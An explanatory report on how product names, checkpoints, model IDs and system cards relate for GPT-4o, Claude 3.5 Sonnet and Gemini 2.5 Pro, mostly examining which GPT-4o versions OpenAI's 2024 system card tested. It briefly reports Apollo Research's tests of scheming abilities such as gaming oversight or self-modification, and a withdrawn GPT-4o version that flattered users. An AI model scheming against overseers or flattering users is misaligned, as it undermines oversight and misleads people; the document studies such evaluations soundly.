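# Successive model versions under one name: what the safety documents for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tested

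## What do a model's name, its checkpoints and its system card each refer to?

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large language models, which are programs that produce text, and in some cases speech or images, in reply to what a user types, says or uploads. OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Google released the first Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Within months, each company had released at least one more version under the same name.

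Each company also published safety documents describing which dangerous or unwanted things testers tried to get its model to do, how often they succeeded, and what the company did in response. The documents use the product's name, which can refer to several models that behave differently. To apply a published test result to the model that answered a question on a particular day, a reader therefore needs to know which version the company tested.

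### Training and checkpoints

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the safety and performance document for the generation before Claude 3.5, describes this as the stage in which a model acquires its language abilities.

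After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Anthropic also uses a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which it writes down principles and uses them to steer the model during training. OpenAI used post-training to teach GPT-4o, among other things, to refuse to identify a person from a recording of their voice.

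Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Even brief further training changes the weights and so produces a different checkpoint.

This is why a company can change a model's behaviour without a new pre-training run. Pre-training ends with a checkpoint, θ₀, and post-training turns it into θ₁, the checkpoint that goes on sale. To make an update, the company can train θ₁ a little more, or go back to θ₀ and repeat post-training with different data. Either method produces a new checkpoint, θ₂, without repeating pre-training, which is usually the most expensive stage. OpenAI described this routine in its August 2024 release notes for ChatGPT, saying that it keeps "adding good data, removing bad data" and trying out new research methods. It also acknowledged that it could not say exactly how the new version's answers differed from the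 old one's.

Versions that share a name can differ greatly in the behavior a safety test measures. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) compares an early version of GPT-4o with the deployed one on requests to identify a speaker by voice. On requests the model should have refused, the early version scored 0.83 and the deployed version 0.98.

Outsiders often cannot tell how an update was made. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 has the same knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) as the original, April 2024. The shared cutoff is consistent with both checkpoints being built on one pre-training run, but does not prove it. A model can also keep its name when its cutoff changes, as GPT-4o did in January 2025 when OpenAI moved its cutoff in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024.

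Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed, so the checkpoint identifies the model but not everything between it and the user. In May 2025 OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system instructions, the text the company places before a user's messages, so that ChatGPT would more reliably call its image generator when users wanted a picture. Anthropic's developer page *Model IDs and versioning* lists other components that can change around a fixed model: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful content) and the logic that picks each next word from the model's predictions.

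### One question, sent from an app and from a program

The "GPT-4o" that a user picks from the menu in ChatGPT is a product name. OpenAI's servers pass the user's request to whichever checkpoint the company has assigned to that name at the time. A contract submitted for summary on 27 March 2025, for example, would have gone to a new checkpoint. OpenAI's release notes record updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025, all under the same name.

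A developer who wants the same summary inside her own program takes another route. The program sends the contract over the internet to an endpoint, the service address and model ID through which requests reach a model. The model ID is a short text string that states which model should answer. For GPT-4o she had three kinds to choose from:

- `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` is a dated model ID. It names a snapshot, a checkpoint that the company offers to developers under its own dated identifier. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers explains that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent.
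- `gpt-4o` is an alias, a model ID that the company may point at a different checkpoint over time.
- `chatgpt-4o-latest` is an alias too, but a faster-moving one. OpenAI's *Changelog* introduced it on 15 August 2024 as a pointer to the latest GPT-4o model in ChatGPT.

On launch day in May 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the new model was available as both `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`. OpenAI later moved the undated alias, and in July 2026 its developer page showed `gpt-4o` pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although the same list included one from November 2024. The alias therefore did not refer to the newest version, even though its lack of a date could easily suggest that it did.

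So people could send the contract to different models on the same day and all truthfully say they had used GPT-4o. The ChatGPT user got the March checkpoint, as did any program that requested `chatgpt-4o-latest`. A program that requested `gpt-4o` got an older checkpoint, because OpenAI had not yet offered the March version under a dated ID. OpenAI said only that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks.

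Anthropic used a similar system. In early 2025 it offered developers two dated IDs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an alias, `claude-3-5-sonnet-latest`, which pointed to the newer of the two. The company said it typically moved such aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommended dated IDs for finished products. It also promised that models with the same snapshot date were identical on its own, Amazon's and Google's services and did not change. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model IDs have no date, but each still refers to a single fixed snapshot. Whether an undated ID can be redirected to a different snapshot therefore depends on the company and the model generation.

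Even a dated model ID can lead to a checkpoint other than the one it was created for, because the provider can redirect requests. Google did this with a Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoint in May 2025, and it still reroutes requests. Since October 2026, it has automatically sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. By contrast, when Anthropic retired Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 in July 2025, requests to them began to return an error. A developer will notice an error, but after a redirect the program keeps working with answers from another model.

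### System cards, model cards and addenda

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI uses that term, while Google calls its version a model card, as Anthropic did until 2025. The *Model cards* page from Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, defines a model card as a simple, structured overview of how a model "was designed and evaluated".

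System cards vary in content, but two examples give a fair idea of what they cover. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, dated 8 August 2024, starts with the training data and then describes the red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It goes through the risks one by one, with a countermeasure and a test result for most of them. It also includes assessments by outside organisations and a discussion of effects on society. Much of the card concerns speech, which was new in GPT-4o. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 gives more space to intended and prohibited uses, the security of the company's own systems and scores on standard benchmarks. It also includes safety evaluations and an assessment of catastrophic risks.

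The word "system" in OpenAI's term "system card" matters because some of the safeguards the card describes are outside the model. To stop GPT-4o from imitating a user's voice, for example, OpenAI trained the model on approved voices and built a separate classifier that cuts off the audio if the voice deviates from the chosen one. A result for the model and classifier together may not hold for the same checkpoint without the classifier.

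When a new version comes out, a company can write a new card, revise the existing one or add an addendum, which is a supplement covering a new version or ability. Anthropic used addenda for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The front page of its Claude 3 card lists one dated 20 June 2024, for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another dated 22 October 2024, for the upgrade and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google revises its existing cards. Its index of model cards gives a single date for each card, which is 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An addendum leaves the earlier text in place, but when a card has been revised, readers need an old copy to see what the company had published before.

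The companies run some of the tests in these documents because their own safety frameworks require it. A safety framework is a company's set of rules on which dangerous abilities to test for, when to test, and what to do about the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's risk in several categories and bars deployment above a set level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its abilities could be. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and calls for tests that give warning before a model reaches those levels.

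Most of the testing described in a card happens before release. Training tends to continue during that testing, so the checkpoint tested is often not the one the company releases. OpenAI's red teamers, for example, worked on "various snapshots of the model at different stages of training". (The GPT-4o card uses "snapshots" both for internal checkpoints and for versions that developers could call by a dated ID.) Testing early is reasonable because it finds problems while there is still time to fix them, and each fix produces a new checkpoint. But a result from an early checkpoint is evidence about the released one only if there is some reason to think it still holds.

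### Matching a safety claim to a deployed model

Four facts make the connection:

1. which checkpoint the testers tested;
2. which checkpoint the company shipped;
3. whether the two are the same;
4. if they are not, what reason the company gives for carrying the result over.

A shared product name establishes none of these facts. A dated model ID in the safety document would establish the first, and also the third if users received that same snapshot. Where the checkpoints differ, the fourth fact matters most, and a company could support it in several ways. It might have repeated the most important tests on the final checkpoint, or it might argue that the later training was too minor, or too unrelated to the risk in question, to change the result.

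A developer can state in one sentence which model it tested, which model it shipped and why the results carry over. OpenAI did this in June 2025 for o3-pro, a product outside the three cases. o3-pro is a version of the reasoning model o3 that spends more computation on each answer, and its release notes referred readers to the system card for o3 because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model". That is a decent reason to carry over tests of what the model refuses, but a weaker one for tests of dangerous abilities, because more computation lets a model solve harder problems. In OpenAI's own comparisons, o3-pro did better than o3 in science and coding, so a test of o3 could understate what o3-pro can do.

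The argument that an update was too slight to matter also needs evidence. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant the update to improve the length of the model's answers, which gave little reason to expect a safety problem. Its automated monitoring then detected an increase in content flags. Flags are alerts and do not prove that the model did harm, but the increase was enough for OpenAI to return to the earlier version.

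Sometimes a document names only the product, without identifying the version tested. Readers then can't tell whether the company tested the version it shipped, and it would be a mistake to assume either way.

### Releases under the three names

The dates come from the release logs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep for developers. Each row lists one model ID, and two IDs can refer to the same checkpoint.

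| Product name | Release date | Model ID | Type of ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` (also `gpt-4o`) | Dated snapshot and alias |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Dated snapshot |
| GPT-4o | 15 August 2024 | `chatgpt-4o-latest` | Alias |
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Dated snapshot |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620` | Dated snapshot |
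| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` | Dated snapshot |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` | Dated, experimental |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 April 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | Dated, preview |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 May 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | Dated, preview |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05` | Dated, preview |
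| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro` | Undated, stable |

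## Which versions of GPT-4o did the August 2024 system card test?

OpenAI tested several checkpoints of GPT-4o for the system card it published on 8 August 2024. The card labels them with words such as "early", "deployed", "current" and "new", and gives none of them a dated model ID. A developer using `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, released two days before the card, therefore could not tell whether any of the results came from that model. But the timing of the tests, and whether the model replied in text or speech, narrow the possibilities.

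### GPT-4o in early August 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages. The version released on 13 May 2024 accepted text and images but replied only in text. When OpenAI wrote the system card, Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, was still in an early trial with restricted access. Developers had received the second dated snapshot of the model on 6 August.

On the day the system card appeared, "GPT-4o" could mean the May model, the August snapshot or the model behind voice mode. OpenAI did not explain how the August snapshot and the voice model were related, so it is unclear whether these were three checkpoints or two.

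In the card, OpenAI focused on the new risks from speech and on people using ChatGPT. It covered the general safety of text and images mostly in a footnote, which reports no new risks beyond those in its earlier cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The May release offered only text and images, so the card gives little space to the version that had been public for twelve weeks. The card's training cutoff, October 2023, does not identify a checkpoint either.

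### Red teaming from March to June

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI divides the testing into four phases and identifies the models only by their stage of development.

| Phase | Red teamers | Checkpoints | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text |
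| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio |

In the first three phases, the red teamers used an internal tool. In the fourth, they talked to the model in real time through voice mode in the iPhone app, as a customer would.

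OpenAI does not date the individual phases, but the programme began about ten weeks before the May release and ended about six weeks after it. Anything the red teamers found after 13 May came too late to change the model released that day and could only affect later checkpoints. All of the work described in the card finished at least five weeks before the August snapshot came out.

OpenAI notes that outside red teaming of the GPT-4o API, the service through which developers send requests to the model, was still going on when it wrote the card. The card has no results from this testing, and developers are the ones who choose between dated snapshots.

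OpenAI also used the red teaming in later tests, turning the red teamers' examples into scored evaluations and in some cases using their findings to generate synthetic data. It reused their recordings to check its safeguards. For instance, according to a footnote in the web version, examples in several languages showed that the classifier that checks whose voice GPT-4o is using performed unevenly across languages.

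### The early model and the deployed one

OpenAI adapted many of the scored voice tests from existing written ones. It converted the prompts to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, played them to GPT-4o, and graded a transcript of the reply. It judged the sound itself only where the voice was the issue, as in tests for imitation. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech leaves out much of what happens in real use, such as background noise and people talking over each other. It had anecdotal evidence that poor audio and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards.

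For two risks OpenAI published scores from before and after its safety work, labelled "GPT-4o-early" and "GPT-4o-deployed". One is the speaker-identification test, in which correct refusals rose from 0.83 to 0.98. The same test has a second half. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln, because the words identify him and the voice does not matter. On requests of this kind the score rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the deployed model still failed about one time in six. (OpenAI describes the two gains as 14 and 12 points. The published scores differ by 15 and 13, presumably because of rounding.)

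The other before-and-after test covered questions about a speaker's traits. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse when the recording could not support an answer, as with a question about the speaker's intelligence, and to give a hedged answer when it could, as with a question about accent. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

Neither the "early" nor the "deployed" label has a date. "Deployed" most plausibly means the model in the voice-mode trial, since the May release did not produce speech. The early model was probably one of the checkpoints that the outside red teamers used, because OpenAI captions a recording on the web page as an example from "GPT-4o-early red teaming". Which phase of red teaming it came from is unknown.

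In a third test, OpenAI labels the model with the name of the feature, "GPT-4o Advanced Voice Mode". OpenAI compared the model's performance on three of OpenAI's preset voices and on 27 voices of English speakers from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, scores were slightly but not significantly lower for the varied voices. The pattern of refusals did not change with the voice.

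The test for voice imitation depends less on the checkpoint, because it measures the separate voice classifier. According to OpenAI, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice in an internal test set. In English, 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96). Some of the test clips were recordings of people or of other preset voices, so a new checkpoint would not change how the classifier handled them. A new checkpoint could change how often GPT-4o starts to imitate someone, but OpenAI gives no figure for this in the card and says only that such cases were rare.

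### Appendix A: "current" and "new" GPT-4o

Appendix A has the clearest evidence that the card covers more than one released model. In it, OpenAI compares the model behind voice mode, which it calls "New GPT-4o", with the "current GPT-4o model in production". It tested the new model in both text and audio, and the current one in text only. In the table below, "not unsafe" is the share of answers free of unsafe content, and "not over-refuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. Higher scores are better.

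| Measure | Current, text | New, text | New, audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not unsafe, overall | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Not unsafe: sexual content involving minors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Not unsafe: illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Not unsafe: extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Not unsafe: violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
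| Not unsafe: non-violent wrongdoing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Not unsafe: self-harm instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Of the scores for refusing harmful requests, OpenAI explicitly assigns only those in the first column to the text model people were already using. That model was most likely the May checkpoint, because the first GPT-4o update that OpenAI recorded for ChatGPT came on 12 August, four days after the card. But OpenAI does not say when it ran the test or whether "production" meant ChatGPT, the API or both, and by 8 August the API also offered the August snapshot.

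In the card, OpenAI defines "New GPT-4o" by its role in voice mode and does not mention the August snapshot that developers had just received. Although their dates are close, nothing in the card indicates that they are the same model.

In text, the new model did better than the current one on both kinds of sexual content. It did worse on non-violent wrongdoing and refused slightly more harmless requests. These differences are one to three points, and OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts, so it is hard to know how seriously to take them. Suppose the category on minors had 100 prompts. The scores of 0.95 and 0.98 would then differ by three answers, and if the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

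√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.98 × 0.02 / 100) ≈ 0.026,

which is almost as large as the difference itself. With 1,000 prompts the standard error would be about 0.008, and chance would be a poor explanation.

There is a bigger puzzle in the main text of the PDF. A short table there also compares text with audio, and its scores are clearly lower than those in the appendix:

| Measure | Main text of the PDF: text, audio | Appendix A, new model: text, audio |
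| --- | --- | --- |
| Not unsafe | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.99, 1.0 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.89, 0.91 |

The failure rates in the two tables differ widely. The main text implies unsafe answers to 5% of prompts in text and 7% in audio, while the appendix implies 1% in text and a share that rounds to zero in audio. Audio is therefore slightly less safe than text in the main text but slightly safer in the appendix.

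OpenAI describes the same method in the main text and Appendix A. It converted existing text tests to speech and ran its usual automatic grader on a transcript. The main text refers readers to the appendix for "further evaluations" but doesn't explain why the scores differ. An earlier checkpoint, a harder set of prompts or a different version of the grader would each explain the gap. The short table on the web page has the appendix's figures, so the conflict exists only in the PDF. Appendix A is the better source for quoting a number, because its columns are at least labelled with the model OpenAI tested.

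### The framework tests and the meaning of "launch"

The tests for dangerous abilities followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which at the time covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI rated GPT-4o before safeguards as low risk in every category except persuasion, where it was borderline medium. The overall rating was medium because it matches the highest category rating, and this was low enough for deployment.

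The results behind these ratings name only "GPT-4o":

- **Cybersecurity.** The model attempted 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten tries at each. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.
- **Autonomy.** It failed all 100 trials of tasks such as getting another language model to run on a cloud account, though it completed some of the steps.
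- **Persuasion in text.** Its articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. This put text just over the line into medium.
- **Persuasion in speech.** In a survey of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated speech as low risk.

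The persuasion study had a written half and a spoken half, and only the spoken half needed a model that could talk. Even the rating for a single category may therefore combine results from different checkpoints.

OpenAI ran these tests throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". If "launch" means 13 May, the sweep tested the May checkpoint or one close to it, almost three months before the August snapshot came out. If it means the release of voice mode, OpenAI could have run the sweep well into the summer, on a newer model.

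The card does not settle whether OpenAI ran the framework tests before the May release or a later one, though May is somewhat more likely for the text tests. Most of the framework tests are about text, which became public in May, and a later rating could not have informed the decision to release it. The spoken persuasion study, however, was irrelevant to a model that only produced text. In a summary that survives on one reposted copy of the card, OpenAI describes the red teaming as part of the work "carried out prior to releasing GPT-4o", but that work continued until late June, so "releasing" cannot refer only to 13 May. OpenAI may also have run a round of tests before each release.

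### Versions trained for testing

The biology study included a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never released to the public. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, wrote questions about each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. They randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer such questions without refusing.

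OpenAI tested the research-only version because refusals hide what a model knows, and that knowledge remains if someone later finds a way around them. This version's answers therefore give a better idea of the worst case, but they do not show how the public model would respond to the same question. OpenAI does not say which checkpoint it used to make the research-only version. It also reports that "GPT-4o" scored 69% on a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, using the most common of ten answers to each question. It does not identify the version tested there either.

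Some of the other framework tests may also have used special versions. OpenAI mentions "custom training where relevant" but describes only the biology case. For SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems, it reports a score of 19% with "the best available post-training" at the time. The phrase suggests that OpenAI picked the strongest of several versions for the task, which would fit the aim of finding the upper limit of an ability. The version tested may therefore not have been the one on sale.

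### METR and Apollo Research

Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o after its text-only release. METR measures how much AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research studies whether models could deceive the people overseeing them. Because GPT-4o was already public, their results could not have affected the decision to release it in May. They could have informed the release of voice mode, although both groups worked mainly with text.

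METR connected GPT-4o to a simple agent, a program that lets a model carry out a task in many steps, and gave it tasks in virtual computer environments. The tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use. Examples include converting a data file from one format to another, which takes an expert between 5 and 55 minutes, and training a model to recognise monkey calls, which takes almost 16 hours. METR compared the results with those of people working under different time limits. In the PDF, OpenAI reports that METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4.

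Apollo used 14 tasks to test GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which Apollo defines as gaming oversight to achieve a goal. In question-and-answer tests, GPT-4o was strong at reasoning about what other people believe and moderately good at answering questions about itself. It was weak at using such reasoning while acting as an agent, for example at noticing that it could only solve a problem by modifying itself. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. However, Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's full ability, so a more determined attempt might have produced higher scores.

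### Which snapshots could the tests have covered?

The system card gives no dated model ID for GPT-4o. In a table comparing the two models' medical knowledge, OpenAI labels GPT-4 Turbo "GPT-4T (May 2024)" but labels GPT-4o only "GPT-4o".

A snapshot's release date shows that the checkpoint existed by that day, not when OpenAI finished training it. A test from June could in principle have covered the August snapshot, if the checkpoint was ready by then. With that in mind, the most that follows from the dates and labels is this:

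| Test | OpenAI's label | May snapshot | August snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red teaming | "Various snapshots" | Possible | Only if it existed by late June |
| Before-and-after voice tests | "GPT-4o-deployed" | Unlikely, as it had no speech | Unknown |
| Appendix A, first column | "Current GPT-4o" | Likely | Only if the test was very late or used an unreleased model |
| Appendix A, other columns | "New GPT-4o" | No, if it was the "current" model | Unknown |
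| Framework tests in text | "GPT-4o" | Possible | Unlikely if "launch" means May |
| Biology study, extra version | "Research-only version" | No | No |
| METR and Apollo | "GPT-4o" | Likely | Only with early access or in the last two days |

METR and Apollo most likely tested the May snapshot, since it was the only dated one available until 6 August. OpenAI says only that it "worked with" them, so it may have given them a different version. `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` came out more than three months after the card, and there is no sign that any of these tests covered it.

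### Different texts under the same date

The card also exists in several versions. The web page and the PDF are both dated 8 August 2024, but their contents differ, and OpenAI has changed the PDF without changing its date. A copy that OpenAI posted on the preprint server arXiv on 25 October 2024 is an intermediate version.

| Detail | Web page | October 2024 copy | Current PDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
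| METR's tasks | 77 in 30 families | 86 in 31 families | 86 in 31 families |
| METR's finding of no significant increase over GPT-4 | Absent | Present | Present |
| Not unsafe, main text (text, audio) | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.95, 0.93 |
| Coding benchmark with the 19% score | SWE-Bench | SWE-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified, 477 problems |
| OpenAI coding interview | 63% in one try, 95% in 100 | 95% in 100 | 95% in 100 |

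The description of METR's work with 77 tasks has an earlier date than the one with 86. A reader quoted it on 9 August, the day after publication, including a reference to Appendix B that is on the web page but not in the PDF. METR also lists the evaluation as having 77 tasks in 30 families. The earliest dated copy with 86 tasks is from October.

This does not quite prove that the PDF once had the lower number, because an undated repost of OpenAI's PDF already has 86 tasks. The repost lacks the long author list of the October copy, so it is probably older. The web page and the PDF may therefore have disagreed from the first day. It is certain only that the web wording was public by 9 August and that the current PDF is later than the October copy.

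The change to the coding benchmark matters because scores on SWE-Bench are not comparable with scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for faulty problems. Since the result stayed at 19%, OpenAI was probably correcting the name and not reporting a new test. OpenAI did not correct other errors. For example, in both the web page and the current PDF, it cites a rise from 6.1% to 71.4% on a science quiz in Hausa, while the tables give those figures for Amharic.

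The nine additional METR tasks are harder to explain. METR may have counted the same work differently, or it may have run more tasks later. If it ran more tasks, part of a result dated 8 August could come from a test after that day, possibly on a newer checkpoint. OpenAI published no list of changes that would show which explanation is correct.

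## How did later GPT-4o versions differ, and was their safety testing published?

OpenAI published benchmark scores for the May, August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o, so their abilities are fairly easy to compare. It published much less about their safety. Its release notes, changelog and GPT-4o system card have no safety results for the November snapshot. The later version it described most fully is one it released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

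### What OpenAI announced in August and November 2024

OpenAI gave each snapshot a single line in its developer changelog, both times calling it "our newest model in the gpt-4o series". The August snapshot came with Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model's answer fit a format the developer has defined, such as a form with fixed fields. According to OpenAI's announcement, reposted in Moomoo's *OpenAI introduces Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI trained its models to understand complicated formats better and constrained their output to the developer's format. With the feature switched on, the August snapshot scored 100% on OpenAI's own test of following such formats.

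The new snapshot also cost developers 50% less for input and 33% less for output than the May snapshot, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-4o-2024-08-06 now available on Microsoft Azure* (2024).

OpenAI made one statement about safety, which ITPro reported in *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's GPT-4o updates*. It said it had designed Structured Outputs to fit its existing safety policies, so a model using the feature could still refuse an unsafe request. This describes how the feature should work but gives no refusal rate for the August snapshot. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also warned that behaviour changes between snapshots, giving the example that the same instructions could work differently after a move from the May snapshot to the August one.

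In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI emphasised the November version's writing, which it described as "more natural, audience-aware, and tailored". It also said the model was better at handling uploaded files. The three-sentence entry contains no test scores.

ChatGPT users and developers may not have received the same model that day. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024) reports that developers could reach the new version through both `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` and the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which would make the ChatGPT and developer models identical. But TestingCatalog's *macOS ChatGPT app updated alongside new OpenAI 4o model for creative writing* (2024) describes the ChatGPT version as a different model. OpenAI's short notes do not resolve this, so "the November GPT-4o" may refer to two checkpoints. The scores below are for the dated snapshots.

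### Scores for the three snapshots

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of tests and results. OpenAI gave all three snapshots the same short system message ("You are a helpful assistant") and simple instructions without worked examples for most of the tests. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, is included here because it matters to a dispute about the November snapshot. Higher scores are better.

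| Test | Subject | May | August | November | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.7 | 82.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 49.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 40.2 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
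| DROP | Reasoning about a text | 83.7 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 39.0 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 9.5 |

The August snapshot did a little better than the May one in science and general knowledge but worse at reasoning about a text. The November snapshot did worse than the August one in science and especially in mathematics, where it fell below GPT-4o mini. It did about the same in programming and factual recall.

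There is a complication with the mathematics score. OpenAI switched to a newer set of problems, MATH-500, for models "on or after o1". It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, so the November snapshot could fall on either side of the line. But a change of problems is unlikely to explain the drop, because OpenAI describes the new set as drawn from the same distribution as the old one. With 500 problems, the standard error of a score of 68.5% is

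√(0.685 × 0.315 / 500) ≈ 0.021,

or about two points, and the score fell by more than seven.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, found a similar decline when it compared the November snapshot with the August one the day after the release. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reports that the score fell from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, and from 78% to 69% on MATH. The model's score on Artificial Analysis's overall quality index dropped from 77 to 71, level with GPT-4o mini.

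Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, reports smaller differences on its results pages *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. On the hardest problems in MATH, the May snapshot scored 51%, the August snapshot 53% and the November snapshot 50%. On GPQA Diamond, the November snapshot scored 48%, one point below the May snapshot.

The science results conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's one-point gap is between the November and May versions, while Artificial Analysis compared November with August, the strongest of the three in OpenAI's table. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance alone could easily change the gap between two models by five points. The evidence for a drop in mathematics from August to November is stronger, because all three testers found one, though its size ranges from three to nine points.

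Artificial Analysis went further and concluded that the November snapshot was probably a smaller model. Its main additional evidence was that output speed had risen from about 80 to about 180 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. The company had often seen OpenAI's models run faster on launch day, before many customers were using them, but never twice as fast. It advised developers not to move from the August snapshot without careful testing.

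The SimpleQA scores in OpenAI's table, which measure factual recall, are a reason to doubt that the November GPT-4o was a smaller model. Smaller models usually remember far fewer facts. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, scored 41.6 on SimpleQA, while its mini version scored 16.8 and its smallest version 7.6. The November GPT-4o lost barely a point, so if OpenAI did shrink the model, it probably didn't shrink it by much. A change in post-training that favoured style over careful calculation would also fit the scores, but it would not explain the speed.

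Neowin reported that the new version took first place in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The update improved GPT-4o by this common measure but weakened it by another, so a developer who needed correct calculations had good reason to stay with the August snapshot.

### Safety results for the November snapshot

None of these comparisons tests which requests the snapshots refuse. The refusal scores in the August system card are more than three months older than the November snapshot.

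The benchmark scores offer some indirect evidence about safety. The August card rated GPT-4o as low risk for biological threats and cyberattacks, and a version that is no better at science or programming is unlikely to be much more dangerous in those areas. The scores are less informative about persuasion, the only category the card rated as borderline medium, because the November version's main selling point was more engaging writing that was better adapted to its audience. Better writing doesn't necessarily change people's political opinions, but repeating the persuasion study would have been useful, and the release notes don't mention a repeat.

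Later safety documents could in principle fill the gap. One candidate is OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published fifteen days after the November snapshot. It compared the company's new reasoning model with GPT-4o on requests for harmful content. The tests included a harder set of "challenge" prompts and toxic exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harm, OpenAI used the 200 WildChat conversations that its moderation software had scored highest. It also checked for excessive refusals with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

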